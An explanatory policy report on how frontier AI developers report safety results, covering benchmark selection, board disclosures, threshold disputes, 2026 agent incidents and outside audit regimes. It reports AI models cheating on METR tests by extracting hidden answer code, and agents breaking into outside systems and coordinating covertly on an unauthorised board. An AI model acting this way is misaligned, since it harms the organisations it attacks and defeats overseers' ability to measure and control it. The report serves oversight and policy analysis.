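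The operators are right that the two copies' scores could differ by chance, but a developer that publishes the better score still gains on average. If the models are identical and each score has a margin of error of about 21 points either way, the average gain would be roughly six points. It would be larger if the developer entered more copies or if the models differed.

LMArena also has a good remedy, which is to keep collecting votes after the developer has chosen a variant. Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several variants in private, but a model's score stays "preliminary" until the model has received enough new votes after its release. Those votes move a lucky score back towards the model's true level.

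Safety results in a system card go uncorrected unless someone repeats the tests. The leaderboard measures performance, not safety, but several large companies ran many private trials on it when the rules allowed this and a good score was valuable. The method would be the same in a test of dangerous capabilities, except that a developer would want to publish the lowest score instead of the highest.

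### How one scoring rule can change a result

A developer that can choose how to score a trial can get a more convenient answer without running many trials. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 show how much the choice of scoring can change a result. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's test suite has more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and the longest takes a person about a day.

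GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR then had to decide how to count these attempts.

Suppose a model tries ten long tasks. It solves two honestly, cheats on four and fails the other four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 20%. If the tester discards the attempts that involved cheating, it is two out of six, or 33%. If cheating counts as success, it is 60%. METR calculated the time horizon in all three ways:

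| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer notes that under METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, GPT-5.6 Sol could do tasks that would take a person nearly seven working weeks.

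Each rule has a drawback. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with programming ability when it only found the answer key, though breaking into a test system is also a skill that a safety evaluator might want to measure. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

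METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the general trend in AI progress and on OpenAI's own results from other tests.

METR had a usual counting rule before it saw the data, and it also published the alternatives. A developer testing its own model may have no such rule. If its policy called for extra safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours, it could report 11.3 hours and release the model without them. Every number in its report would be accurate, but a reader who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect that another way of counting put the model well over the threshold.

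## Case reports: what boards and regulators were told, and when

Lawsuits, leaks and break-ins sometimes reveal what a developer's published safety reports omitted. These cases are too few and too disputed to show how often developers mislead anyone, but they give some idea of who knew about a problem, whom they told and how long that took.

### OpenAI's board before November 2023

OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Staff threatened to leave, and on 21 November the company decided to rehire him. The directors had the power to dismiss him, but they depended on him and his managers for information about safety.

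Helen Toner, a director from 2021 until the dispute, gave her account on a podcast in May 2024. She said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked (transcript in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*). *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) also reports her claim that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

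According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This allegation is specific enough for records to confirm or refute.

OpenAI's main answer is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which finished in March 2024 after conducting dozens of interviews and examining more than 30,000 documents. In the summary OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that the directors had lost trust in Altman, but that concerns about product safety had not led to their decision to remove him. It also found that they had acted without making a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond, and that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not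 publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024).

When Toner spoke out, Bret Taylor, the new board chair, cited the review and said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the matter, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. He and another new director, Larry Summers, made the same argument in the *Economist*, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*.

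The review's summary explains why the board fired Altman, but Toner's complaint was about whether he had told the board the truth. Both accounts could be correct. The directors might have fired him because they had lost trust in him generally, without fearing any particular product, even if some of the statements that made them distrust him were about safety processes. The summary contains no finding on whether those statements were accurate.

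In May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in the California trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit challenging OpenAI's shift from charity to business. She said Altman had once wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she answered no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She also complained that he told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

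Toner testified that she was used to the board being left uninformed, Daily Journal reported. Another former director, Tasha McCauley, said they had "real doubts" about trusting what the chief executive told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The jury also heard from David Schizer, a governance expert paid by Musk's side. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that no board should accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer was an opinion about a hypothetical, so it is not evidence that Altman did this.

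Altman defended his honesty in general terms, calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported that when Musk's lawyer asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there had been times when he had not. The jury rejected Musk's claims, according to Tabios' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). But the case concerned OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told the board about safety.

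The witnesses had reasons to be hostile to Altman. Toner and McCauley had voted to fire him, Murati now runs a competing company, and Musk owns another. But Murati testified under oath, and she and Toner describe separate occasions on which Altman overstated a safety clearance. This makes it fairly likely that people overseeing safety at OpenAI sometimes received wrong information. Whether Altman knew it was wrong is much harder to establish. A busy executive at a company preparing several releases at once could mistake a pending approval for a final one.

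OpenAI changed its board and some of its rules after the dispute. It added an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, which could in principle bring a safety complaint to light without the chief executive's help. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she worried the new directors had less safety experience than those they replaced. OpenAI had emphasised the new directors' experience of running large organisations and dealing with complex regulation. Both descriptions may be fair, but a director who can't judge a test result has to rely more on the person presenting it.

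### Days instead of months

On 11 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave people to test its models. Eight people familiar with the testing told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had only days and that the tests had become less thorough, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) notes that OpenAI used to allow months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that it allowed six months for GPT-4 and quotes a current tester calling the change reckless.

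When another reporter asked about the story, a company spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's newly updated Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its risk thresholds. The reply did not address the story's central claim, because a policy can't show how long testers had for a particular model.

Eight sources are a good number for a story like this, and the change they describe is what one would expect if a developer loses money with each week of delay. However, the sources were anonymous, and readers cannot tell which models each of them worked on. The comparison with GPT-4 may also exaggerate how much testing was lost. Testers in 2023 had to invent many methods that later testers could reuse, and software can now run thousands of test questions overnight.

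Some safety testing takes as long as it used to. A trial of whether a model helps beginners with laboratory tasks depends on how fast people work, and an expert who finds a new way to elicit a dangerous answer needs time to investigate it. A developer in a hurry would probably drop this kind of testing first. It could then run more tests than before and publish a longer system card, but still know less about the worst risks.

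Developers could settle much of this dispute by stating in the system card the dates when testers received the final model and finished testing it, and how many hours specialists spent on it.

### What OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex

Other disputes concern what a developer's own rules mean. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the company's first model rated "High" for cybersecurity, meaning it might help someone do real harm with cyberattacks. OpenAI's safety framework bars the company from releasing a High model before putting safeguards in place, as Fortune (2026) explained on the day of release.

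According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company guarded against misuse by training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and using automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a weaker model. The dispute is about a separate set of safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged within days that the framework required those safeguards too and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI may have breached its duty under SB 53 to follow the framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, sets out the argument:

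1. OpenAI said that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods.
2. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the opinion of its internal experts. It accepted that it had no definitive way to measure it.
3. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said that it had clarified the meaning in the system card for the model.
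4. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone, so the company could not rule out the autonomy in question. It added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, also read the documents and found no ambiguity. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that two other critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, hold the same view. She writes for the Midas Project, which made the complaint, but she also cites page 29 of OpenAI's safety report, where the company acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

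The critics have the better case about procedure. A company that thinks its rule is unclear can amend it before it has a finished model waiting for release. OpenAI instead gave its preferred reading in the document that accompanied the model. That reading also depends on the model lacking autonomy, which OpenAI can't measure reliably, and under a cautious rule that uncertainty would be a reason to add the safeguards. This doesn't prove that OpenAI misread its clause, and SB 53 excuses a mistaken statement if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith.

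California's Attorney General has not taken a public position on the question. His office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. His November 2026 lawsuit relies on other laws, so he isn't asking a court to decide what the clause requires.

The case could also discourage cautious ratings. In the model's system card, OpenAI said it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. If the company had rated it lower, nobody could have accused it of omitting the safeguards that a High rating requires. A developer's lawyers may therefore ask for stronger evidence before the company uses the higher label again.

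Gallagher describes two similar disputes at other developers.

| Release | The developer's rule | Reason for the complaint | The developer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: Grok Code Fast 1 (2025) | No deployment if a model lies more than 50% of the time on an honesty test | It scored 71.9%, a week after xAI published the rule | The rule did not apply to a coding model |
| Google: updated Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) | New evaluations when an update brings meaningful new abilities or a material improvement | It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google published no new risk results | It ran on a model that Google had already evaluated, and further tests confirmed that it was safe |

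A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, though she has no direct proof. One critic selected the cases in the table, and Google's reply might well be accurate. But each company arrived at the interpretation that let it release on time, without needing any outside body to agree.

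The best evidence that such rules tempt developers to understate their systems' capabilities comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped to write Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy. He said that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since crossing certain thresholds could have forced the company to slow down while its rivals carried on. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result. He gave this account when explaining Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its commitment to pause, so it also served as a defence of that decision. But he had little reason to invent a pressure that casts doubt on his own company's past assessments.

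### When developers reported the 2026 incidents

In 2026 four developers disclosed that their AI agents had accessed outside computer systems without permission. The table shows when each incident happened, when the developer discovered it and when the developer told someone. It draws on OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack (August 2026), the Associated Press, Anadolu Agency (July 2026), KTVU, and Freedman and Hadfield's *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026). "Not given" means that these sources give no date.

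| Incident | When it happened | When the developer discovered it | Notice to the victim or an authority | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, when OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible | Not given, but Hugging Face noticed the attack itself | 16 July from Hugging Face; by 25 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI: US government websites | Summer | Not given | Not given | By 25 September |
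| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Late July | Not given | 30 July |
| Google: three companies | May | Not given | Not given | September |
| Meta | Not given | Not given | Not given | By 8 August |

Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause. According to Freedman and Hadfield, OpenAI says it had also noticed suspicious activity. If Hugging Face's security team had been weaker, the public might have had to wait for OpenAI to disclose the attack.

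Anthropic looked through its records only after OpenAI's announcement, and found that its models had broken into three organisations since April, taking data from one and leaving malware in another case. OpenAI did not identify its agents until 20 July, so Anthropic must have discovered the break-ins after that, and it told the public within ten days. By then, at least the earliest break-in had gone undiscovered for nearly three months or more.

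SB 53's reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident. If a similar law covered Anthropic's incidents, the company could have met a 15-day deadline even though the earliest break-in was months old. A 48-hour deadline would have shortened only the last few days of the delay. To shorten the rest, a regulator would have to require developers to monitor their tests and keep searchable records. A deadline that runs from discovery may even give developers a small reason not to look for incidents, much as a duty to publish can discourage testing.

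Google's case is harder to judge. If the company discovered the May break-ins at once, it kept them from the public for more than three months and spoke only after a newspaper asked. If it discovered them in September, it may have acted quickly. Google could also have privately told the affected companies or a government long before it spoke publicly. The public date alone is therefore weak evidence of secrecy, particularly in California, where incident reports to the state are confidential.

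The order of events suggests that one disclosure can lead to another. Once OpenAI had shown what could go wrong, Anthropic had an honest reason to check its own records. It also had a selfish reason, because its victims might now look for signs of a break-in and find them first. This resembles a result by Kartik and colleagues, in which firms reveal more as others do, provided that they lose something by hiding information. The effect may be weak, since Google disclosed much later.

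The attack also reopened the argument about OpenAI's thresholds. The company's framework has a level above High, called Critical, at which development may not continue without specified safeguards. Calvin and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in July that the models involved seemed to have reached it. One of those models was already public and another was still in testing. The break-in is strong evidence of what the models can do, because it worked against a real company's defences. But the framework's definition of Critical involves more than one successful attack, so somebody has to judge whether the models meet it.

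### Results that developers reported against their interest

On 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it named Astra its first model at that level, the rating its critics had been demanding. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

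In late September, OpenAI shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

These decisions are a problem for any simple theory that developers always interpret results in favour of release. They fit at least four motives:

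- **Concern about harm.** The people in charge may have believed the results and not wanted to put the public at risk. OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra.
- **Legal risk.** By September, the Hugging Face attack had brought the company under close scrutiny. A low rating that later proved wrong could have become evidence in court.
- **Advertising.** A Critical rating also tells customers that the model is extremely capable. OpenAI claims in its launch material that Astra leads the field in cybersecurity.
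- **Self-protection.** A model that exceeds its instructions can damage the systems of the company that runs it, and few business customers would want to buy it.

The Astra rating is limited evidence of good faith. OpenAI could still sell the model two days later, so the rating was a far smaller sacrifice than cancelling the release would have been. It did bring real burdens, including restrictions on the most advanced uses and the pause in internal work, but a company with purely commercial aims might have accepted them in exchange for a reputation for candour and a useful claim about its product's power.

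Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was more expensive, because the company gave up the revenue from a model it had planned to sell within weeks. Advertising is also a poor explanation, because the news came out through the *Wall Street Journal*, and saying that a model "does not stay within its limits" would discourage customers who want it to work unsupervised. Legal risk and self-protection remain plausible motives, and either would have led OpenAI to the same decision as concern for the public.

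Regulators need to know whether a developer's motive will last, not which motive was decisive. Fear of a lawsuit may fade if California loses its case. A developer's interest in protecting its own systems is more durable, but it applies only to dangers that would hurt the developer. A self-interested company would have much less reason to hold back a model that obeys its owner perfectly but gives a stranger excellent help with a weapon.

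### Which cases become public

Freedman and Hadfield, who both support licensed outside verification, argue that the public knows about the hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. That claim is a little too strong, since Hugging Face announced its own breach first. But their broader point is sound, because if a developer's agents break into a system without its owner noticing, and the developer says nothing, the incident may never become public.

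Former employees who are free to speak can tell boards and regulators some of what a developer has not. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused or broke the agreement risked losing shares they had already earned. Hetzner reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, gave up his shares to avoid being bound by the agreement. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause should not have existed. The clause could deter former employees from speaking without ever being enforced, because they could not be sure the company would never use it.

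OpenAI's prominence in these cases does not show that it behaves worse than its rivals. A failed attempt to fire its chief executive made its former directors famous, and several of them later testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by a hostile co-founder. Directors at another developer might have the same complaints but no reason to make them public.

Most prompt, complete reports are also missing from the record, because they rarely make news. Suppose developers have 100 bad results, report 80 promptly and hide 20. If journalists cover one in 20 of the prompt reports and a quarter of the hidden results come out, the record will contain four prompt reports and five cases of concealment. More than half of the known cases then involve concealment, although developers hid only a fifth of their results. If developers become better at hiding and only one of the 20 hidden results comes out,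 four of the five known cases will be prompt reports. The record will look much better, although developers hid just as many results as before.

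## Outside evaluators: who chooses, pays and publishes

Journalists and courts uncover only part of what developers leave out, and usually after something has gone wrong. An outside evaluator, meaning a person or organization that tests a developer's models or checks its safety claims without being employed by it, could find a problem earlier. But the developer usually chooses the evaluator, which gives an evaluator who depends on being invited back a reason to be lenient. According to Brundage and colleagues, the developer can also strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any review that uses its private information.

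### Five arrangements

Most outside evaluators so far have worked at the developer's invitation. A group such as METR tests a model before release, usually through an external connection that lets the group send requests and read the answers. An embedded evaluator instead works inside the company, with continuing access to its systems and staff. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models under voluntary agreements with developers.

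The other two arrangements are mostly proposals. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to certify developers against safety outcomes. An insurer would assess a developer before agreeing to pay for harm the developer's models cause.

| | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Access | Who may block publication | Who bears the cost if an unsafe model passes |
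|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited evaluator | The developer | The developer, or the evaluator's donors | Usually the model alone, through an external connection | The developer, as far as the contract allows | The public and the developer; the evaluator risks its reputation |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer, so far | No settled rule | Internal systems, staff and documents | Depends on the agreement; one proposal lets the developer redact only sensitive material | The same |
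| Government institute | The government, but the developer must agree to take part | Taxpayers | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Depends on the agreement | The public and the developer; the institute risks its reputation |
| Licensed IVO, as in the federal FRONTIER bill | The developer, from a list of licensed bodies | The developer | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The IVO reports to the federal government, which limits the developer's control | The public and the developer; the IVO could lose its licence |
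| Insurer | The developer, from the insurers willing to cover it | The developer, through premiums | Whatever the insurer demands before it sells a policy | Both, because the assessment is normally private | The insurer up to the policy's limit, then the developer and the public |

Government institutes have the funding with the fewest conflicts of interest, because developers can't threaten their income. A developer can still refuse an institute access to its next model, except where the law requires access, as in the European Union. An institute that wants to keep testing therefore has some reason to avoid a public dispute with the developer.

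The developer also wants to keep its model secret, and the evaluator wants to keep its questions secret so that the developer can't train for them. Brundage and colleagues describe software called PySyft that lets the two run a test together inside protected hardware. Anthropic and AISI have tried it, though only on small systems that no customer uses.

### How sure an auditor can be

"Outside experts reviewed the model" can mean that they spent two weeks sending it questions or two years reading the company's internal messages. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish these reviews. The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

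| Level | Typical length | What the auditor works from | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, a few private documents and, largely, the company's word | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
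| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to several systems, samples of test logs, decision records and staff interviews | Sloppy practice; favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model, continuous monitoring and any member of staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
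| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, short-notice inspections and checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The paper's cost estimates carry "very high uncertainty". In January 2026 it said that AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year, but that the top two levels were not yet feasible. It recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some of its authors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, and so might gain from a larger market for audits.

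The important step for selective reporting is from AAL-1 to AAL-2, where auditors start to rerun the developer's own tests. Suppose a developer reports 100 results and has misreported five. Auditors who rerun ten at random have a 42% chance of finding at least one of the five, and rerunning 30 raises the chance to 84%. They can't pick a test that the developer left off the list, so AAL-2 also includes samples of raw logs. If the developer removed the test from the logs too, only the higher levels would be likely to reveal it.

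An accurate audit can also mislead if it looks at the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues give four ways this can happen:

- The auditor checks the company's best-known model and misses a riskier one elsewhere in the company.
- The developer changes the filters, tools or hidden instructions after the audit.
- Each part is safe alone, but the parts are dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may help with them as part of a longer automated task.
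- The public product is well defended, but the stored model weights are easy to steal.

The Hugging Face attack fits the first of these because it came from agents in an internal test. Even a fully accurate audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed it.

The paper sensibly proposes that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst and state this in the report, as financial auditors do. The unraveling argument works much better here than with a system card, because the auditor knows what it asked for and didn't get.

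### Evaluators inside the company

To provide higher assurance, evaluators need to see how the company works. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should have roughly the same access as an employee who does the same kind of risk assessment. They point out that onsite evaluation is common in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Inspectors in those industries have legal backing, but embedded evaluators at AI companies still depend on the company's invitation.

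METR did the first such assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. Finding several with so little effort suggests that there were more.

The second assessment followed the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August to find out what the agents had done and why. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR thought the attacking agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

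According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators could not query the model or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far more material than a small team could read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The review is fairly good evidence about the conduct the evaluators saw but weak evidence about anything else. Without access to the model, they could not change the instructions and see whether the agents would attack again, which would have been the natural way to test an explanation of the agents' motives. They also had no direct access to the infrastructure data, so they could do little to confirm for themselves that their record was complete. Nothing suggests that OpenAI hid anything from them, but a review like this could not have ruled it out.

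Charnock and colleagues want both sides to agree on terms before the evaluators arrive:

- **Access.** Evaluators get whatever they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it must explain to them.
- **Confidentiality.** The developer can vet evaluators, supervise them, keep them away from unrelated work and limit what they take off the premises.
- **Leaving.** Contracts can impose a cooling-off period, a wait before an evaluator takes another job in which the developer's secrets would be useful.
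- **Publication.** Evaluators publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer may redact sensitive material, but not a finding that is merely embarrassing, and the evaluators tell readers whether the redactions matter to the conclusions.
- **Escalation.** One senior employee must answer for the company's response. Serious concerns go to the board or a similar body and, if that fails, perhaps to the government.

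The publication rule is the best of these. The developer would still make the first decision about what is sensitive, but the evaluator could warn readers that "the redactions affect our main conclusion" without revealing secrets. California's SB 53 lets developers redact their own documents with no outsider to add such a warning.

Cooling-off periods can protect independence as well as secrets. An evaluator who hopes to work for the company soon may judge it too leniently. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for moves in both directions, since someone who has just left the company may be asked to judge their own work. But very few people can do this job, and a long wait would exclude some of the best.

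As with its own tests, a developer that decides when each outside assessment takes place can schedule it for a quiet month. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents. A developer that can end the arrangement at will still has a powerful threat, so the contract should at least require notice and let the evaluators say publicly why they left.

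### The case for licensed verifiers

A government that wants more than voluntary access could employ inspectors itself or license private ones. Gillian Hadfield has developed the private option, which she calls "regulatory markets". The state would set safety outcomes and license independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would compete to check whether developers meet them. Dean Ball, another supporter, compares this arrangement to bank supervision, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

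Supporters of private verifiers argue that regulators lack expertise and move too slowly. Verifiers, they say, can hire specialists more easily than an agency can and replace an outdated test without waiting for a new law. Supporters also expect competition to reward verifiers with better methods. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea and sponsored California's SB 813, says that a government can revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field".

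That threat is more convincing for common failures than for rare ones. If a verifier approves a model that leaks customers' data every week, everyone will soon know. But a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping to cause a catastrophe will almost certainly not cause one, so the verifier that approved it will appear to have done good work, and a stricter competitor won't have visibly better results.

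The Institute for Law & AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs. Illinois, California and the federal bill partly address this by forbidding developers to make payment depend on the audit's result, but none of them stops a developer from hiring a different auditor the next year.

With so few developers, an IVO could lose much of its income if one left. Suppose an IVO has four clients, each worth $3 million a year in profit, and one threatens to leave unless it gets a favourable report. If the IVO refuses, it keeps the other three and earns $9 million. If it gives in, it earns $12 million, unless the regulator finds out and revokes its licence. If it considers only money, the IVO will give in whenever it thinks the chance of losing its licence is below one in four. A large accounting firm with 1,000 equal clients would give in only if the chance was below one in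 1,000.

A government could change that incentive by assigning the verifiers itself and paying them from a central fund, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment. The IVO in the example would then lose nothing by being strict. It would also have less reason to improve its methods, because doing so would no longer win it clients. Random assignment among a few good verifiers seems worthwhile despite this drawback, at least until a regulator has another way to tell which of them do careful work.

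A variety of technology trade associations opposed an earlier version of SB 813, while AI safety groups supported it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Supporters can cite the industry's opposition as evidence that developers don't expect to find lenient verifiers, but the trade associations may have objected to the expense, or to any rule at all.

### What happened with the 737 MAX

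The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has Boeing employees check designs on its behalf, even though they work for the company that wants the approval. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA could not hire enough engineers to replace them.

In the 737 MAX, Boeing included flight-control software called MCAS that could push the nose of the plane down automatically.

1. Boeing first designed the software with limited power. During flight testing it increased the amount by which MCAS could move part of the tail each time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5.
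2. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two.
3. The FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know how much the software had changed. They agreed to leave it out of their training report, and airline pilots did not learn about it from their manuals.
4. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a sensor made MCAS push the nose down again and again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

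In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. The settlement mostly concerns what Boeing employees told the agency, so better-qualified FAA engineers would not necessarily have prevented the deception. But the FAA had delegated much of the flight control review to Boeing, which made the deception more dangerous because the agency was less likely to notice the change itself.

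The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but lets the FAA approve the individual company employees who act for it, bans their employers from interfering with them, and adds penalties for withholding safety-critical information. The FAA must also review assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical system. Boeing changed the 737 MAX's software to compare both sensors. In 2019 the FAA took over issuing the final certificate for each new 737 MAX, and it began to return part of that job to Boeing only in September 2025.

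AI developers also change their models late in testing, and an evaluator who has approved an early version may never hear about the changes. A government could easily copy the first two changes Congress made by approving the people who evaluate a model and punishing a developer that pressures them. The FAA's main source of power is that an airline can't fly passengers in a new design without the agency's approval, and that would be harder to copy in AI.

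### Making insurers pay for mistakes

The Institute for Law & AI proposes replacing the hired verifier with an insurer. Developers would have to buy liability cover, and an insurer that asked too few questions would have to pay from its own capital if the model caused harm. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but leniency would cost the insurer money in a way that it doesn't cost an auditor.

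This works well when losses are frequent and the policy covers most of them, neither of which is likely for an AI catastrophe. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm, and the law requires $1 billion of cover. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $1 million. Safeguards that cost $2 million a year and halve the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 million a year but the fair premium by only $500,000, so the developer has little reason to buy them just to save on insurance.

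A higher limit would help, unless it were so high that no insurer would sell the policy. Insurers might face losses on several policies at once if developers' models shared the same flaw. Some may not want to sell this coverage at all. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have asked governments to decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and they urge governments to answer quickly either way.

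Insurers would also have very little data. Suppose five developers go ten years without a catastrophe. If the annual risk at each was one in 1,000, the chance of this happening is 95%. If the risk was one in 100, the chance is still about 61%. An insurer therefore can't learn much from the record about which premium to charge. An underwriter who charged far too little could look successful for a decade, as could a verifier who approved everything.

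The insurer would have to fall back on safety evaluations, with the same problems of elicitation and access as everyone else. But it would be a better customer for evaluators, because it loses money, up to the limits of the policy, if their report understates the risk. Insurance also looks more promising for losses such as leaked data and break-ins, which happen often enough for insurers to learn from the claims.

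### The rules in December 2026

Most of the audit rules have not taken effect, and some may never do so.

| Measure | Status | Does it require an outside check? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Yes, an annual audit for large developers |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026; takes effect January 2027 | No, using an IVO is voluntary |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; registry due by January 2029 | No, but auditors will have to register |
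| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026; not law | Yes, annual audits for large developers and continuing assessment by an IVO for the largest |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026; not binding | Only as a voluntary promise |
| Pledges on embedded evaluators | Made by Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 | Only as a voluntary promise |

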